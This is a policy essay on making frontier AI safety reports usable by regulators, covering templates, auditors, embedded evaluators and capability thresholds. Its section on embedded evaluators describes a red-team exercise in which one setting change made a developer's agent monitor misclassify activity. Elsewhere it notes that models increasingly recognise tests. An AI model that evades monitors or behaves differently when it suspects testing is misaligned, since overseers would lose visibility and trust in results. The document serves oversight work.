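Most proposals for improving AI safety reports would give officials better information or have someone independent check it. Fewer address what agencies do with that information. Even if a company filled in a template perfectly and attached every transcript, an agency could still take no action.

| Proposal | What it would mostly improve | Who would bear most of the cost |
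|---|---|---|
| A standard format, with raw records on request | Understanding and checking results | Developers, though they already hold most of the records |
| A public list of developers' judgement calls | Understanding results | The AI Office, which would maintain it, and developers |
| Outside auditors | Checking results | Developers, or taxpayers if the state pays |
| Evaluators inside the companies | Receiving and checking results | Developers and the evaluators' own organisations |
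| State thresholds with automatic consequences | Making a decision, with the power to enforce it | Developers whose models cross a threshold, sometimes wrongly |

### A standard format for results

A good template would supply much of what an official needs to interpret a score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 questions for reports on chemical and biological tests. Under their scheme, a developer would state, among other things:

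- how many questions the test had, how often the testers ran it, and how uncertain the score is;
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards switched on;
- which results would have pointed to a dangerous ability, and which would have ruled one out;
- what evidence would prove the company's conclusion wrong, and whether it wrote this down before testing;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

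The question about time is useful because a company that allowed two days had probably already decided to release the model. If an answer is too dangerous to publish, the developer would give it to an independent body such as AISI, which would add its own statement to the public report.

Reports on tests of AI agents need extra details. A template in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes the instructions given to any AI that graded the results, records of some typical failures, and a graph of how performance changes as tasks get longer.

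Reporting all this should take little extra work, because a competent testing team needs the same information itself. The main objection is that a company can report every detail of a test that was too easy. McCaslin and colleagues accept that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. But a weak test is much easier to spot when the report states, for example, that the model had only one attempt at each task.

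#### Missing tests and raw records

A template can't reveal a test that the developer left out. One remedy would be a confidential register where developers list planned tests before running them and later account for each one, as medical researchers must for many clinical trials. An official who saw three favourable results could then check whether the company had run other tests without reporting them.

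Testers might object that they often invent new tests when a model surprises them. The register could let them add a test at any time, with the date and a reason. The agency would mainly look for tests that disappeared.

Officials also need the right to ask for transcripts. The AI Office has this right under the Code of Practice, but Cal OES does not, and California would probably have to change its law to grant it. New York's new office might be able to establish it with a rule.

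The number of records an official needs depends on the claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal aimed at a leading AI research conference, sorts safety claims into five types and lists the records needed to check each. An official might need only one transcript to confirm that a model can break into a server, but hundreds to check a claim that it can't.

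The agency should pick the transcripts itself, for example by drawing 300 at random from a numbered list. Developers will reasonably worry about leaks, particularly of biology transcripts. Officials could read the biology transcripts at the developer's offices, as developers in Illinois can require their auditors to do.

### A public list of judgement calls

Even complete records can hide decisions that look technical but aren't. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) includes an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so it sometimes refused tasks in tests of its capabilities. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks.

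This choice can greatly change a score. Suppose a model completes 20 tasks out of 100, fails 50 and refuses 30. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes, 20% if they count as failures, and 29% if testers leave them out. OpenAI chose the most cautious method, but an official who compared its 50% with a competitor's 20% could easily conclude that OpenAI's model was more dangerous.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public, structured list of the points where developers must make such choices. The list could follow the stages of the Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why. The Office could then see which companies were unusual and question them, but it would not tell developers what to decide.

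Some choices matter more than the scoring method. OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests alone would not have settled whether that was acceptable.

Such a list needs care, as another of Martino Lena's examples shows. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but the White House's September request to withhold new models from AISI may have been part of the reason.

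If this fails, it will most likely be because companies' lawyers write the entries. They could spend weeks producing a hundred paragraphs about "balancing relevant considerations" from which the Office would learn nothing. To reduce this risk, the Office could begin with a short list of perhaps ten choices that visibly change results, such as how to treat refusals, when to stop testing and how many attempts to allow, and let companies choose from fixed answers wherever possible.

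### Who would choose and pay the auditors?

Auditors could do much of the checking that agencies lack the staff to do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. Depending on the audit, these experts could interview the company's staff and examine a model's internal workings and training, how the company divides its computing power, and records of how it made decisions.

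The paper by Brundage and colleagues defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, at which auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, so for now an official should not read a clean audit as proof that a developer was honest.

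The usual arrangement in auditing is that the company picks the auditor and pays the bill, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections:

- auditors disclose their financial ties to the company;
- standard contracts make it harder to shop around for a friendly auditor;
- people wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction;
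- a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" can take away a firm's accreditation.

They model the last of these on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One simple way would be for the agency to collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the federal government's classified hacking tests. These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, and they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor adds time and cost, but these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

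California has started to build a market for auditors with SB 813's framework for independent assessors and AB 1405's auditor registry. With a registry, developers normally choose and pay their own auditors. The registry would help officials check whether an audit came from a recognised firm, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to commission an audit. An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

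The EU is working on the same problem. In July, nineteen organisations attended a workshop on how the AI Office could score outside evaluators for expertise and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores would apply to evaluators that developers engage. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) placed the experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own tests outside the workshop's scope.

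#### Would agencies still need their own experts?

The AI Office would still need specialists if auditors read the transcripts, but fewer of them. On the assumptions used earlier, reading 300 transcripts from every evaluation in the EU's Model Reports could take 60,000 hours a year. If auditors did that work and the AI Office rechecked one transcript in 20, the office would spend 3,000 hours a year, which would require about four specialists.

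Those four would need enough expertise to notice when an auditor had asked the wrong question, and to decide what to do when an auditor and a developer disagreed. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that it is risky for a regulator to delegate the analysis and keep too few people who understand it. Auditors would also recruit from the same small pool as the agencies, so a rapid expansion of auditing could leave governments with fewer experts than they have now.

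Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and safeguards. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. The White House Accord, by contrast, sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

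Some risks depend on what a company does internally, so a tester who only has access to the model can't see them. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the software misclassify the agents' activity and made the monitoring much more likely to miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems.

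*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such work routine. Independent evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. They would assess how the company monitors its agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Since the first trials, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

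How useful embedded evaluators are will depend on the terms they work under. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board, and funding that continues even if their report is unflattering. Under its terms, companies could delay publication only for a limited time, and redact only to protect things like security, privacy and trade secrets.

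A clause letting a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish could undo much of this. Charnock and colleagues mention the option as a way to reassure companies worried about their reputation, but a company would be most tempted to use it after a bad finding, when the public most needs the report.

Embedding evaluators has drawbacks for developers. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets, and courts can force them to hand over what they find. If the scheme stays voluntary, the companies that take part accept a legal risk that the others avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workspaces, company-owned laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Developers could also reuse some of the work, for example in the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires.

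The drawback of this plan for governments is that they hear about serious concerns last. Evaluators take a concern to a senior employee and then to the board, and it reaches a government body only if they fail to deal with it. An agency could learn of a problem months late. Giving the agency each full quarterly report when the company gets it would be better, though employees might then speak less freely.

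#### Hungary's proposal

Hungary wants the evaluators to come from the EU, and in October it published a discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of European experts. They would take part while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks, and intervene if necessary, even by slowing or stopping work on a model they judged too risky. On 1 December, the science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough (Bede 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

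This is the only embedding proposal that covers all five parts of using a result, because the people who saw the evidence could also act on it. It would also be the hardest to carry out. Placing two experts at each of ten developers would take 20 people, about half of the AI Office's safety unit. The EU would probably need to change the AI Act's exemption for research. Most of the companies are also American. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe, but the US government might well object to European officials halting work in San Francisco.

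Evaluators who share an office with engineers for years may also start to adopt the engineers' point of view. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

The AI Office is at an earlier stage and will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists basic open questions, such as who should grade the evaluators, what they should see, and how long a developer may delay publication. The Office could eventually write the answers into the Code of Practice.

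### Should crossing a threshold trigger action?

Developers currently set the thresholds, and officials choose whether to respond. Political support for stricter rules is growing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models in September. California's November recommendations call for the state to set baseline standards. A stronger rule would also specify in advance how officials must respond to a result, as the Federal Reserve does when it raises a bank's capital requirement based on its stress test.

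Suppose a state required a government review before the release of any model that completed at least 20% of the tasks on a hacking test with 100 independent tasks. A model whose true success rate is 15% would reach that limit by chance about 11% of the time. A more dangerous model, with a true rate of 25%, would stay under it about 10% of the time. With 400 tasks, each kind of error would happen less than 1% of the time.

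Adding tasks doesn't correct for differences in how thoroughly companies test. A careful company that allowed ten attempts at each task might score 30%, while a careless one with a similar model allowed one attempt and scored 12%. The rule would delay the careful company's model. To avoid rewarding weak tests, the state would have to set a minimum effort or run the test itself, and keep updating that minimum or test as methods improved.

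The case for waiting is that testing is too immature to support such a rule. AISI thought it was too immature to certify models as safe, and evidence from 2026 partly supports a broader version of that view. Models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test. Estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumptions, so whether a threshold of 2 triggered an automatic response would have depended on who chose them.

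Even an immature test can reveal a danger, because a model that completes a dangerous task once without cheating has shown that it can do it. A government could therefore act on worrying results without treating reassuring ones as grounds for approving the model.

The first response could also be a small one, such as requiring more tests. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), writing for the Commission's research service, recommend a tiered approach, with more rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that cross a set capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. A mistake at this stage means some weeks of unnecessary testing for a company. A ban would need much stronger evidence, and probably a human decision with a right of appeal.

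Missing evidence could also be grounds for delaying a model's release. A developer would have to wait if it had not explained how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, or if it refused to provide transcripts. This rule would not require agreement on how much hacking ability is too much. As in drug approval, the company would be responsible for filling gaps in the data.

### Is more reporting worth it?

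The expense of these changes is probably not the main issue for the largest developers, though sceptics of regulation argue that the changes would burden companies for little gain. If ten people worked on reports all year at $1 million each, the $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million, and 0.1% for one with $10 billion.

Time is a bigger problem, because the people who can explain a test are often needed to run the next one. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies already write their reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely. Having to fill in a different form for each of four governments would make this worse. The sceptics are also right that a report nobody reads is wasted work, as Europe's backlog of chemical files suggests.

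This is a good argument against requiring long narrative reports, but a much weaker one against requiring a common format and access to records that companies already keep. Governments could accept one another's templates. They could also review each requirement after two years and drop it if the agency's staff couldn't name a question they had asked because of it.

Other critics worry that reporting is too weak and takes the place of real limits. A developer can describe a dangerous model accurately, file the report on time and release the model anyway. Politicians can then point to the law as proof that they have acted. California's history partly supports this worry, since Newsom vetoed the stronger SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later.

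Yet SB 53 does not seem to have blocked stricter rules, since a state agency was recommending much stricter ones less than a year after it took effect. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers, who support SB 53, say that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Reports would also help states set limits. A state that wanted to cap hacking ability would have to know how scores vary between companies and from year to year, and comparable reports are the most practical way to find out. But the critics have a point about timing. AISI already finds that models can sustain long hacking operations, so collecting several years of comparable data before setting any limit would be a poor plan.
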